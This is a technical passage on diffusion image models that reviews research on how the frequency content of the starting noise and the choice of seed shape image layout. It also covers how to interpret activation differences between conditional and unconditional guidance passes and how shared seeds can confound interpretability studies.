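The second step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variance in a collection of patches. For a noisy patch y, the standard Gaussian estimate is

D(y) = μ + Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + σ²) · (uᵢ · (y − μ)) · uᵢ

where σ² is the variance of the noise, μ is the average patch, uᵢ is the i-th pattern and λᵢ is its variance. These statistics come from a generic set of natural image patches. If σ² is 25, a pattern with a variance of 100 keeps 80% of its strength and one with a variance of 1 keeps about 4%.

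Given the same noise, networks trained on ImageNet, human faces and animal faces produced similar layouts, and so did this patch-PCA denoiser. The denoiser has no prompt and no learned objects, so any layout it shares with a trained network must come from the noise and the general statistics of images. A version built from patches of encoded images produced layouts similar to Stable Diffusion's. *Seeds of Structure* also proves that, if patches are Gaussian, no denoiser that processes only one patch at a time can do better than patch-PCA. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks work this way, but the matching layouts suggest that they do something similar at first. Disturbing the low-frequency patterns in the noise changed the image dramatically, while disturbing the high-frequency ones left the layout and subject almost unchanged.

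Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026), in *Colorful-Noise*, measured how much each frequency band of the starting noise contributes to SDXL's images. They split ten noise latents into low, middle and high bands, with cut-offs at 25% and 75% of the frequency range, and recombined the bands in all 10 × 10 × 10 ways. For each of 40 prompts, they checked whether images made with the same low, middle or high band looked alike. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are tight and well separated and about 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.375 for images grouped by low band, 0.031 by middle band and −0.011 by high band. Among images that already shared their low band, the score for the middle band rose to 0.43, so the middle band mainly adjusts details within a composition set by the low band.

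Cohen and colleagues also put the low frequencies of a photograph into the noise and ran SDXL with an empty prompt. Over 500 photographs, the low frequencies of the output had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to those of the photograph. Injecting the middle frequencies produced nearly uniform grey images, and injecting the high frequencies had little effect. The team tried six strengths for each photograph and reported the best result, so these are best-case figures.

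The injected frequencies have to be weak. Cohen and colleagues multiplied those from photographs by about 0.2 and those from coloured sketches by about 0.04. The Gaussian formula suggests that this is because the sampler multiplies a wave by √λ, so the noise should contain the desired wave divided by √λ. For a variance λ of 100, that means multiplying the desired wave by 0.1. For sketches, replacing only the lowest 3% of the frequency range was enough to control the picture's colours and general structure.

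Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test on transformers in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, using FLUX.1 [dev], FLUX.2 [dev], Qwen-Image and SD3.5-Large. They split the starting noise into a coarse part, the averages of 2 × 2 blocks, and a fine part, which is the remainder. In FLUX.1 each block is one image token, so the coarse part amounts to 16 of the token's 64 numbers. They then redrew one part at random, kept the other part and the prompt, and ran the 50-step sampler again.

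To compare the runs, they took the network's previews of the finished image over the first steps and subtracted the average preview for that prompt across seeds. This removes whatever the prompt produces regardless of the noise. When they redrew the fine part, the remainder had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 with that of the original run, but when they redrew the coarse part, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero. Early previews consist mostly of coarse structure, so the test provides little evidence about texture or small objects. The result for composition is very clear and holds in all four models.

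Two further measurements fit the Gaussian account. In these models, the variance of the finished latents across seeds is 100 to 1,000 times as large at the coarsest frequencies as at the finest, so the ratio of 100 in the worked example is realistic. Duan and colleagues also gave the network only the coarse noise and had it generate at half resolution. Without guidance, the compositions in FLUX.1 [dev] and Qwen-Image correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with those of the full-resolution runs. Guidance makes the two resolutions diverge because it amplifies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, which varies with resolution.

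### Trigger patches and reliable seeds

Several of these effects were known from experiments before anyone had tied them to coarse noise in transformers. In 2024, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, reported that some small areas of the noise attract objects. They drew 20,000 noise latents and used each with 25 prompts, five for each of five kinds of object, such as bears and handbags. An object detector then located the object in every image. For each noise latent they calculated a "trigger entropy", which despite its name is an average of two variances:

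H = ½ · (Var(x) + Var(y))

Here x and y are the coordinates of the object's centre in each image. A value near zero means that the object always appeared in the same place. With the five prompts about sports balls, nearly 10% of the noise latents had a value near zero. Ban and colleagues call the area of the noise responsible for this a trigger patch.

To test whether the patch itself causes the effect, the researchers cut it out and pasted it elsewhere in a different noise latent. The object usually appeared at the new location more often than with either of two controls. A random patch from the source noise succeeded 1% of the time. Fresh noise with the trigger patch's mean and variance succeeded 8% of the time, which shows that the arrangement of values inside a patch matters, not just its overall brightness. Statistical tests also showed that trigger patches differ from ordinary patches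 of noise, and that the most effective ones differ the most.

They also trained a detector to predict object positions from the noise alone. It scored 0.325 on a standard measure of object-detection accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a detector trained on shuffled labels, which could learn only that objects tend to be near the centre. An ordinary detector scores 0.596 on photographs. When the detector also had to identify the object, its score fell to 0.091. A trigger patch therefore influences where an object appears much more than what the object is.

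In the published version, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the transplant with other samplers, aspect ratios and fine-tuned models. They also found that, whatever the noise, stop signs tend to appear high in the image and handbags low, as in photographs. Their main experiments used an older kind of model that makes 512 × 512 images and takes in the prompt through cross-attention. How well trigger patches carry over to an MM-DiT is still unknown.

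In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) generated 512 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 by running eight seeds on each of 64 prompts. The prompts combined eight kinds of object with eight backgrounds, and each asked for four objects of one kind in front of one background. Because every seed was run on the same prompts, differences between the seeds can't be due to the choice of prompts. For each seed, the team averaged the attention maps for the object's name across its 64 images. Attention was concentrated in different areas for different seeds, and the areas also varied by seed in PixArt-α, a transformer. The maps alone don't show how much of the variation in position comes from the seed and how much from the prompt.

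Some of these arrangements make a prompt easier to satisfy. A seed that spreads objects over four separate areas suits "four apples" better than one that crowds them together. Li and colleagues compared five seeds, using 480 images for each. The best seed gave the right number of objects in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. With new kinds of object, the figures were 38.3% and 17.5%. They then screened 100 seeds and kept the best three for each number of objects from two to six. On new prompts, using these seeds raised counting accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 34.3% to 40.3% in PixArt-α.

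The largest study of seeds, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2024), used 1,024 seeds and 22,512 prompts to generate 46 million images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. Within a category such as "horse", the object's position, size and depth stayed much the same for a given seed when the adjectives in the prompt changed. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures, pale skies or borders.

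In the study, a classifier was more than 99.9% accurate at identifying which of the 1,024 seeds had produced an image. This is weaker evidence about composition, because the researchers could not determine which features the classifier used. It may have relied on faint traces of the noise that no viewer would notice, so its accuracy doesn't show that seeds determine visible features to a similar degree.

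Much of this evidence comes from U-Nets, and not all of it has a counterpart on transformers:

| Finding | U-Nets tested | Transformers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse noise sets the composition | SDXL and others | FLUX.1 [dev], FLUX.2 [dev], Qwen-Image, SD3.5-Large |
| Opposite noise gives opposite images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and others | DiT with class labels |
| A picture's low frequencies steer the output | SDXL | FLUX.1 [dev], example images only |
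| Seeds favour certain areas | Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, SDXL Turbo | PixArt-α |
| Some seeds count better | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α |
| The Gaussian formula predicts the early steps | small unconditional models | none |

FLUX was also harder to steer than SDXL. Cohen and colleagues needed about six rounds of adjustment per result with FLUX, compared with two for SDXL, and had to inject weaker signals, which limited their use of realistic photographs.

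### Where the noise loses its hold

A prompt can override the noise, although it doesn't always succeed. Ban and colleagues asked for an object "on the right side" and used noise with a strong trigger patch on the right, a strong one on the left, or no single dominant patch. They sorted the images by where the object appeared:

| Where the object appeared | Patch on the right | Patch on the left | No dominant patch |
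|---|---|---|---|
| right, as asked | 63.5% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| left | 6.3% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| both sides | 6.3% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| unclear | 23.9% | 23.7% | 53.7% |

When the prompt and the noise conflicted, the image followed each about equally often. The balance probably depends on how well the model interprets spatial instructions. Wang, Fan and Pan's small transformers, for instance, have an attention head that computes an object's position from the relation word. In a model with such a circuit, the noise has less influence and mainly affects what the prompt doesn't specify.

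The starting noise and the prompt can also conflict over colour. When Cohen and colleagues injected a coloured picture into all of the noise and prompted for different colours, the images mostly kept the injected colours. When they injected colour into only part of the noise, the model often kept the coloured area but turned it into something else that fitted the prompt. With a weaker injection, the images followed the prompt more closely but sometimes lost the layout.

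An image's content is harder to predict from the starting noise than its layout is. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a property of the finished image from the starting noise, using small U-Nets that take no prompt. For faces, the classifiers predicted whether the person would be smiling with 60.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, guessing the class gives 10% accuracy. The classifiers reached 47.0% on the images that an ordinary classifier later labelled with most confidence, and 18.1% on those it labelled with least. This grouping depends on the finished image, so nobody could use it to pick out the predictable seeds in advance.

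All of these links weaken if the sampler adds fresh noise after each step. An ideal sampler of this kind (DDPM is the best known) exactly reverses the training process, which adds noise to an image until almost no information about it remains. Its starting noise would therefore carry almost no information about the final image. When Chen and colleagues added fresh noise to generated faces up to the starting level, their classifiers were right about who was smiling only 50.4% of the time. They also found that, with DDPM sampling on images of handwritten digits, confidently labelled images were no longer easier to predict from the starting noise than the rest.

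Noise added during the run can also shape the layout. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NFCDS*, filtered the noise added back to the image at each step of a face generator and concluded that its low frequencies govern the global structure, especially early in the run. Their filter also removed part of the network's estimate of the noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh noise. Duan and colleagues provide evidence from transformers. When a sampler switched from low to full resolution early in the run and used fresh noise at that point, the result differed from the original image about as much as when they redrew only the coarse part of the starting noise.

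In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, changing the seed partway through a run had no visible effect. This only seems to contradict the point above, because the test used DDIM, which in its usual setting adds no fresh noise for a new seed to change.

The usual samplers for FLUX, SD3 and Qwen-Image are deterministic, but the same seed can still give different images when the sampling settings change. Duan and colleagues found that running FLUX.1 [dev] with 4 steps instead of 50, from the same noise, changes a person's identity as well as the colours and layout. The large early steps follow the network's velocity too crudely to reach the same image. Changing the guidance early in the run also changes the image.

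A good seed may be good only for one model and one set of settings. The same seed number produces different noise in Stable Diffusion, whose latents have four channels, and in FLUX.1, whose latents have sixteen. Xu, Zhang and Shi repeat their search for every model. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, images from the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and images from the worst had an FID of 31.97, and the ranking held up on a second set of prompts.

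Even within one model, a seed that ranks well on one measure may not rank well on another. Xu, Zhang and Shi selected the seeds that were in the top quarter of the 1,024 for both FID and a human preference score. They found 65 in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 in SDXL Turbo, close to the 64 (1,024 × ¼ × ¼) expected by chance if the two rankings were unrelated.

Training can also make a model less dependent on favourable starting noise. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both models on images made with reliable seeds, changing only the query and key weights in the attention layers. Counting accuracy rose to 48.5% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 41.0% in PixArt-α. The same training on images from random seeds gave 41.8% and 35.0%, respectively. The models had apparently learned to produce good layouts from ordinary noise.

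## What comparing the text-conditional and unconditional passes can show

The prompt and the starting noise both shape an image, and a single run doesn't show which of them produced a given activation. One way to estimate the prompt's contribution is to run the network with and without the prompt and compare the activations. Several studies have found the two sets strikingly similar. The meaning of that similarity depends mostly on which latent the network received in the run without the prompt.

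### Three ways to pair the passes

Let h(z, t, c) be the activation at some layer for latent z, noise level t and prompt c, with ∅ for the null prompt. A prompted run produces the latents zₜ. An unconditional generation from the same starting noise produces z′ₜ, and one from different noise produces z″ₜ. A researcher can pair the prompted activation with any of three unprompted ones:

| Pairing | Unprompted activation | Same in both | Different | What the comparison measures |
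|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared latent | h(zₜ, t, ∅) | weights, noise level, latent | text input at this step | what the prompt changes in this step's computation |
| shared seed | h(z′ₜ, t, ∅) | weights, noise level, starting noise | text input at every step, latent from the second step on | what the prompt has changed since the run began |
| independent seeds | h(z″ₜ, t, ∅) | weights, noise level | text input, starting noise, latent | how alike two unrelated runs are |

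Classifier-free guidance (CFG) uses the shared-latent pairing. Since only the text input differs, any difference between the two activations must come from the prompt. With a shared seed, the difference has two parts:

h(zₜ, t, c) − h(z′ₜ, t, ∅) = [h(zₜ, t, c) − h(zₜ, t, ∅)] + [h(zₜ, t, ∅) − h(z′ₜ, t, ∅)]

The first bracket is the shared-latent difference. The second has the null prompt on both sides, but each side uses the latent from its own run. It is zero at the first step, when both runs start from the same noise, but it can soon become larger than the first. In the earlier guidance example, the prompted run moved one number in the latent from 0.50 to 0.461, while an unconditional run would have moved it to 0.482. The network then processes a different latent in each run, and by the middle of the run it may be denoising a cat in one and a landscape in the other.

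How much an early difference affects the final latent depends on the step at which it arises. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RA-CFGCache* for a different kind of disturbance, the error from reusing an old prediction at a single step while computing every other step in full. They divided the change in the final latent by the error at that step, and this ratio, averaged over 100 prompts, varied systematically from step to step. Differences of the same size at two steps can therefore change the final latent by different amounts, and the step where a gap began can't be inferred from its final size.

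The shared-latent difference leaves out the prompt's effects at earlier steps. Once the prompt has put a cat into the latent, the activations of the two passes may barely differ. The difference also depends on which latent the passes share. Running both on z′ₜ, the latent of the unconditional generation, would generally give another value, because the word "cat" has a different effect on a latent that contains no cat.

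With independent seeds, one pair of runs can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the noise. Averages over many runs can, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. Independent and shared seeds therefore give the same mean difference in the long run. Shared seeds usually need fewer runs, since much of the variation due to noise cancels within each pair. Similarity scores are not averages of differences, so independent and shared seeds may not give the same mean score. Independent seeds instead provide a baseline for these scores, the similarity that two runs have just because they come from the same network.

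### Measuring the difference at each layer

When the passes share a latent, their image tokens are identical on entering the first block. Each block then adds an update u to the residual stream, so the difference after block L is the sum of the differences between updates so far:

D_L = Σ (uₗ(c) − uₗ(∅)), summed over blocks l = 1 to L

The difference between the two passes in the image tokens' residual stream starts at zero and builds up across blocks, so the first few blocks may look alike for any prompt. A large difference at block 30 may have arisen as early as block 5. Comparing the update each block adds is therefore a better way to find where the prompt has its effect than comparing the residual stream. Text tokens are harder to compare than image tokens because a word such as "dog" in the conditional pass may have no counterpart in the unconditional pass.

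The most common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The norm of the difference is often more informative. For two vectors of equal length, the two measures are related by

‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖ = √(2 − 2·cos(a, b))

so a cosine close to 1 leaves room for a sizeable difference. If a and b are the final predictions of the two passes, guidance then multiplies that difference by the guidance scale s:

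| Cosine similarity | Difference, as a share of the vector's length | Same difference after guidance with s = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 111% |
| 0.86 | 53% | 185% |

The pattern of the difference across channels can matter more than its overall size. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, used this pattern to detect requests for nudity and violence before the image was finished. They ran both passes on the same latent and subtracted the unconditional activations from the conditional ones at a single block, at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. For each channel, they computed the mean and root mean square of the difference over all image positions and fed these to a linear classifier. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 92.4% of unsafe prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 95.8%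 in Z-Image, averaged over several prompt collections.

Using step 5 alone, the classifier caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violent ones, averaged over five models. In Z-Image, detection of violence rose from 42.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 14, as expected if the difference builds up through the blocks. The prompt's content therefore reaches the image tokens early and in a form that a linear classifier can use. The result is weaker evidence that subtraction is the best way to extract that content, because Li and colleagues varied the layer, the step, the statistics and the classifier but always used subtraction. Like any probe, the classifier shows only that the information is present.

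Activation patching gives causal evidence. If the two passes share a latent, copying a block's output from the unconditional pass into the conditional pass removes the prompt's contribution at that block without changing the picture in the latent. Copying from a separate run also brings in that run's picture. Turri and colleagues copied large channels between separate runs, which is why their method could transfer a whole subject.

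The effect on the image also depends on which pass receives the patch. Suppose that patches change the unconditional prediction by δu and the conditional prediction by δc. As Liu and colleagues show, the guided prediction then changes by

(1 − s)·δu + s·δc

With s = 3.5, guidance multiplies a change in the conditional pass by 3.5 and a change in the unconditional pass by −2.5, so an identical change in both passes keeps its original size. This is why Surkov and colleagues got no stripes when they added a "tiger texture" feature to both passes of SDXL.

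### How alike the passes are

In *Joint Branch-Space Transform Coding for Diffusion Activation Quantization with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared activations from the conditional and unconditional passes at 112 linear layers of DiT-XL/2, the largest of Peebles and Xie's models, over 64 runs. The median cosine similarity (uncentred correlation) was 0.859 when the two passes came from the same run and shared a latent, and 0.328 when they came from different samples.

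The common part of the two activations is much larger than the part that differs. In the median layer, the mean square along the main shared direction was about 13 times that along the perpendicular direction. But the similarity falls by more than half when the passes have different latents, so most of it depends on the latent being the same. The score of 0.859 therefore doesn't show that the network treats all classes nearly alike. The control changes both the class and the noise, so the drop can't be attributed to either one. These measurements come from a class-conditioned model with weights and activations compressed to four bits, and text-to-image models may give different values.

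The two passes' final predictions are similar too. *How Much To Guide* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2025) measured their cosine similarity in SD3, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-Σ, using 20 prompts with one image each. It was high almost throughout the run, and in many models it did not rise steadily. The task itself probably explains much of the similarity. At high noise, both passes have to predict much the same noise, which they can largely infer from the latent they share. At low noise, that latent already contains a nearly finished picture.

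An earlier proposal was to switch guidance off once the text-conditional and unconditional predictions became similar enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that in these models this would often happen within the first step or two, which is far too soon. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they applied guidance for the first 30% of the steps and used only the unconditional prediction after that. CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell from 25.52 to 23.41, so the prompt still mattered after that point even though the two predictions were similar.

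Most of the evidence on attention comes from attempts to save computation, which amount to patching experiments. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *DiTFastAttn* that, for certain heads and steps, the attention outputs of the two passes had a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. They then copied the conditional pass's attention output into the unconditional pass wherever this changed the step's final output by less than a set threshold.

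The search chose copying in the early steps for a class-conditioned DiT, but mostly in the final steps for PixArt-Σ, where it was combined with another shortcut. At cautious settings, the DiT and PixArt-Σ at 1024 × 1024 produced images of nearly the original quality. However, the search could also limit attention to nearby patches or reuse outputs from earlier steps, so the quality scores don't isolate the effect of copying between passes.

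Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *TR-DQ*, found that self-attention was similar across the two passes at every step in the front and rear blocks, and less consistently elsewhere. They therefore shared attention between the passes in the front and rear blocks. Sharing modestly lowered CLIP scores in their results, although they conclude that it doesn't harm quality. Compressing an image model to eight bits lowered its score from 0.258 to 0.249, and sharing attention lowered it further to 0.233. With four-bit weights, sharing lowered the score from 0.252 to 0.246.

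One would expect this kind of copying to worsen the fit to the prompt, because giving the unconditional pass the conditional pass's attention makes the two predictions more alike, which weakens guidance. Copying the whole prediction would reduce the difference to zero and stop guidance altogether. *FasterCache* (2024), which presents a method for speeding up video models, includes this extreme case. In the middle and late steps, the two passes' predictions at the same step were more alike than predictions from neighbouring steps. But using the conditional prediction for both passes rendered intricate details poorly, so even very similar passes can differ in ways that affect the picture.

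### Variation between prompts at fixed noise

A researcher can also compare prompts with one another instead of with the null prompt. Wu, Zeng and Zhang (2025) did this in *Fine-Grained Caching for Diffusion Transformers with Few Calibration Conditions*, using 16 classes and five seeds in DiT-XL/2, and 12 prompts and three seeds in FLUX.1 [dev]. They fixed the starting noise for each seed, ran every class or prompt separately, and recorded the output Z of each attention or MLP module at each step k.

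They first subtracted the average over prompts, which leaves the part of the output that varies with the prompt:

Qₖ(c) = Zₖ(c) − mean of Zₖ over prompts

They then calculated how much this part varies at one step, and how much its change since the previous step varies:

V_raw(k) = mean over prompts of ‖Qₖ(c)‖² / D

V_diff(k) = mean over prompts of ‖Qₖ(c) − Qₖ₋₁(c)‖² / D

Here D is the number of values in the output. The final score compares the two in decibels (dB):

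G = 10 · log₁₀( ½ · (V_raw(k) + V_raw(k−1)) / V_diff(k) )

A score of 10 dB means that subtracting the previous step reduces the variance between prompts tenfold. The average score across module types was 18.23 dB in DiT-XL/2 (about a 66-fold reduction) and 14.66 dB in FLUX.1 [dev] (about 29-fold). In FLUX, scores ranged from 6.79 dB for the MLPs in the single-stream blocks to 22.60 dB for the text-side MLPs in the double-stream blocks.

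As a control, Wu and colleagues subtracted the previous step of a different prompt. The mean score, calculated slightly differently, fell from 18.04 to −3.28 dB in DiT-XL/2 and from 14.28 to −5.87 dB in FLUX. Unrelated deviations would give about −3 dB, because the variances of two independent quantities add. The large positive scores therefore depend on subtracting the previous step of the same prompt.

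These numbers show that whatever a prompt changes in a module's output at one step is still there at the next. They aren't evidence that prompts hardly affect the activations, because a large effect that persists would score just as highly as a small one. Wu and colleagues state that the outputs still depend on the prompt, but they don't report V_raw as a share of the whole activation, which is needed to judge the size of the effect.

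The study compares runs that share a seed but follow separate trajectories, so Q also includes the divergence that accumulates between them. Part of the persistence may come from the latent, which changes little in a single step. If one run is drawing a fox and another a teapot, their activations will differ in much the same way at the next step, even if the text has stopped contributing. The text-side MLPs probably also score high because the sampler gives the network the same prompt embeddings at every step.

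### Nearly parallel condition vectors

Extreme similarity also appears in the vectors that carry a class label into the network. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, examined six class-conditioned models of the DiT family. In these models the label enters only through AdaLN, as the sum

c = y + τ

where y is the class vector and τ is the timestep vector. The average cosine similarity between the sums for different ImageNet classes was between 0.90 and 0.99. The sums also seemed to use very few of their 1,152 dimensions. To measure this, Pham and colleagues calculated the participation ratio,

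PR = (Σ |cᵢ|)² / Σ cᵢ²

which equals the number of dimensions if all are equally large and 1 if a single one dominates.

But every class has the same τ at a given step, and adding the same vector to two others makes them more alike. The effect is easy to calculate. Adding τ leaves the difference between two class vectors unchanged, since (y₁ + τ) − (y₂ + τ) = y₁ − y₂. If the class vectors are equally long and the sums are too, then

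1 − cos(c₁, c₂) = (‖y‖² / ‖c‖²) · (1 − cos(y₁, y₂))

A long timestep vector makes the first factor small and pushes the similarity of the sums towards 1, however different the classes are.

Pham and colleagues do test this, though only in an appendix, where they repeat both measurements on the class vectors alone:

| Model | Similarity, class + timestep | Similarity, class alone | Share of dimensions used, class + timestep | Share of dimensions used, class alone |
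|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.90 | 0.78 | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| SiT | 0.99 | 0.54 | 2.3% | 37.4% |
| MDT | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| LightningDiT | 0.98 | 0.72 | 2.1% | 36.4% |
| MG | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.7% | 43.7% |
| REPA | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.4% | 41.6% |

The timestep explains much of the similarity. In REPA, for example, the unrounded similarity is 0.9946 with the timestep and 0.5194 without it, so by the formula the class vector is about a tenth as long as the sum. The timestep also explains most of the apparent sparsity, because the class vectors alone use far more dimensions. Some similarity remains without the timestep, especially in MDT, so the class vectors have a direction in common.

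This changes how to interpret the pruning experiments. When Pham and colleagues set the eight largest dimensions of REPA's sum to zero, FID rose from 7.2 to 524, meaning the images were ruined. They conclude that the largest dimensions carry the class's meaning. Their finding that 15 to 20 dimensions account for most of the variation between classes supports this, because the timestep adds no variation between classes when it is held fixed. The ruined images are weaker support, because the largest dimensions may carry much of the information about the noise level, and a network without that information would produce bad images for any class.

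Removing the 448 smallest dimensions at every step hardly changed FID. Removing the 762 smallest, about two thirds of the total, raised FID to 9.2 and lowered the Inception Score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the images are, from 176 to 125. That is a noticeable loss, although the paper describes quality as largely unaffected.

In SD3, the pooled text vectors for different prompts have a similarity of 0.995 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.994 in the 8-billion-parameter one, even without the timestep, so the timestep doesn't explain the similarity. The vectors must share a large component across prompts, but the measurements don't show where it comes from. SD3 also receives the prompt token by token through joint attention, so similar pooled vectors don't imply that prompts have similar effects.

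The class-conditioned models have no such second route, yet REPA draws entirely different animals from vectors that are 99% similar. Cosine similarity therefore reveals little about a vector's effect. Comparing the two passes on a shared latent avoids the problem with the timestep, because both receive the same τ and subtracting one from the other removes it.

### Problems with the unconditional baseline

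Subtracting the unconditional activations from the text-conditional ones removes only what the two passes have in common, so the result depends on the empty prompt as much as on the text prompt. The network may respond to an empty prompt in a specific way. Qwen-Image, for instance, tends to draw a generic portrait, so subtracting its unconditional activations from those for "an apple" could give a mixture of "more apple" and "less portrait".

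When a model has several inputs, designers of guidance methods have to decide what "unconditional" means, and their choice changes what the difference between the two passes measures. *Controllable Layer Decomposition for Reversible Multi-Layer Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that takes a text and a reference image. The unconditional pass removes only the text, so that subtracting it from the conditional pass cancels the shared structure and leaves the text's contribution. *V-Co* (2026) studies a model that denoises pixels and semantic features side by side, and reports that the most effective unconditional pass came from dropping the conditions during training and also blocking the path from the semantic features to the pixels.

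The network may also be worse at unconditional than conditional prediction. Under the joint training that Ho and Salimans introduced, it usually receives the null input only 5–20% of the time, as Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues note in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025). They found that models fine-tuned for a new kind of input often lose much of their ability to generate realistic images without that input. They then combined the fine-tuned model's conditional prediction with another model's unconditional prediction.

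For Versatile Diffusion, which produces variations of an image, this lowered FID from 8.38 to 6.68 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the replacement, and to 6.29 with PixArt-α. For Zero-1-to-3, which draws an object from a new angle, LPIPS error fell from 0.182 to 0.163 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and to 0.158 with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Versatile Diffusion and Zero-1-to-3 both descend from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in each case the best replacement was a different model.

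In such a fine-tuned model, a large gap between the passes may partly reflect a poor unconditional pass rather than a strong effect of the new input. The remedy is also hard to apply to interpretability. Predictions from two models can be combined if both describe the same latent, but the same direction in the two models' internal activations doesn't generally represent the same thing. Generating a few complete images with the null prompt provides at least a rough check on the baseline.

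The two passes are also harder to compare in guidance-distilled models such as FLUX.1 [dev], because it is unclear how often, if ever, these models were trained on empty prompts. Even with perfect distillation, the student's output for a prompt would be the guided prediction, v(∅) + s · (v(c) − v(∅)), while its output for an empty prompt would be v(∅). The difference between them would be s times as large as in the teacher, so the student's passes would look less alike than the teacher's, even though both models had learned the same thing about the prompt.

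Subtracting an average over many prompts, as in the caching study, avoids the null input. The baseline then depends on which prompts the researcher chose, and an average over only 12 may reflect the particular subjects of those prompts. Researchers can also compare two prompts that differ in one word, on the same latent. One prompt then serves as an explicit baseline for the other, but the result applies only to that change of wording.

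## How shared starting noise can pass for structure in the architecture

Averaging over prompts removes only what differs between runs, so if all the runs started from the same noise, the effects of that noise stay in the average. These effects recur for every prompt and in both passes of classifier-free guidance, just as a property of the network would. The network and the noise are confounded because both stay fixed throughout the experiment, so we can't tell from the recordings which of them produced a pattern.

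### How the mistake arises

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the attention heads of a diffusion transformer do regardless of the prompt.

1. The researcher sets the seed to 0, as sample code often does, and runs a thousand prompts. Every run starts from the same array of random numbers.
2. By chance, the coarse part of that noise is unusually strong in the bottom-left corner.
3. The network amplifies coarse noise more than fine noise, so the corner develops in a similar way in every run. The latent carries the effect from step to step.
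4. The researcher averages the attention maps over all thousand prompts. Dogs, cars and castles blur together, but the corner stays sharp.
5. A head that attends to the corner now looks like part of the network's design.

More prompts don't help. They make the average more precise, but it still describes how the network behaves on a single draw of noise.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* reports that in Stable Diffusion 2.0, seed 0 occasionally gives images a thick dark border on the left, and seed 50 sometimes adds something like a photo frame. Someone who studied that model using only seed 0 could find components that respond to a dark left edge and mistake them for a feature of the architecture.

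### A worked example

Suppose that an activation h is the sum of three vectors at right angles to one another. The vector a comes from the network and is the same in every run, n depends on the starting noise, and p depends on the prompt. Their squared lengths are 4, 9 and 1:

h = a + n + p

‖h‖² = 4 + 9 + 1 = 14

Now compare a pass that has a prompt with a pass that has the null prompt. Only p differs between them, and in this example the two versions of p are also at right angles. (Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions nearly always are.) The cosine similarity is the overlap divided by the squared length:

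shared noise: (4 + 9) / 14 = 13/14 ≈ 0.93

independent noise: 4/14 ≈ 0.29

Only the second figure reflects the network alone. More than two thirds of the overlap in the first comes from the noise. The first figure would also be 0.93 if the network part were 13 and there were no noise part, so we can't tell from it how much of the similarity comes from the network.

Two runs with the same prompt and different noise have a similarity of (4 + 1)/14, or 0.36. The three similarities are enough to recover all three parts. The noise part is 0.93 − 0.29 = 0.64, which is 9/14, and the prompt part is 0.36 − 0.29 = 0.07, which is 1/14.

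Jiang and colleagues found a similar drop in DiT-XL/2, from 0.859 to 0.328, but they changed the class along with the noise. Comparing runs of the same class with different noise would help separate the effects of class and noise. Even so, real activations don't split into three separate parts, because the prompt can change how the network uses the noise.

Runs may share more than their starting noise. Pham and colleagues found similarities of up to 99.98% between the condition vectors of a model that generates images of people in given poses, and up to 99.99% in one that generates sound for videos. They measured these vectors before any denoising, so starting noise can't be the cause. In their image models, a timestep vector common to all the inputs explained much of the similarity.

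### When runs should share their noise

Sharing the noise is the right choice if the question is what the prompt changes. Subtracting one pass from the other then cancels both the network part and the noise part:

(a + n + p) − (a + n + p′) = p − p′

The difference has a squared length of 2, all of it due to the prompt. With independent noise, the difference also contains n − n′, which has a squared length of 18, so the prompt accounts for only 2 of the total 20. Averaging over N such pairs shrinks the noise contribution to 18/N, so reducing it to a tenth of the prompt's contribution takes 90 pairs, whereas a single pair with shared noise has no noise contribution. This is why *DifFRACT* used the same seed for the two images in each intervention pair.

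One pair is still too few, because changing a prompt may have a different effect with another seed. Researchers usually solve this by sharing the noise within each pair and varying it between pairs. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?*, used this design to test a small network that adjusts the starting noise to suit the prompt. They used 100 prompts with five seeds each, and for every seed they generated one video from ordinary noise and another from the adjusted version of the same noise. They kept everything else the same, so any difference within a pair came from the adjustment.

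### Crossing prompts with seeds

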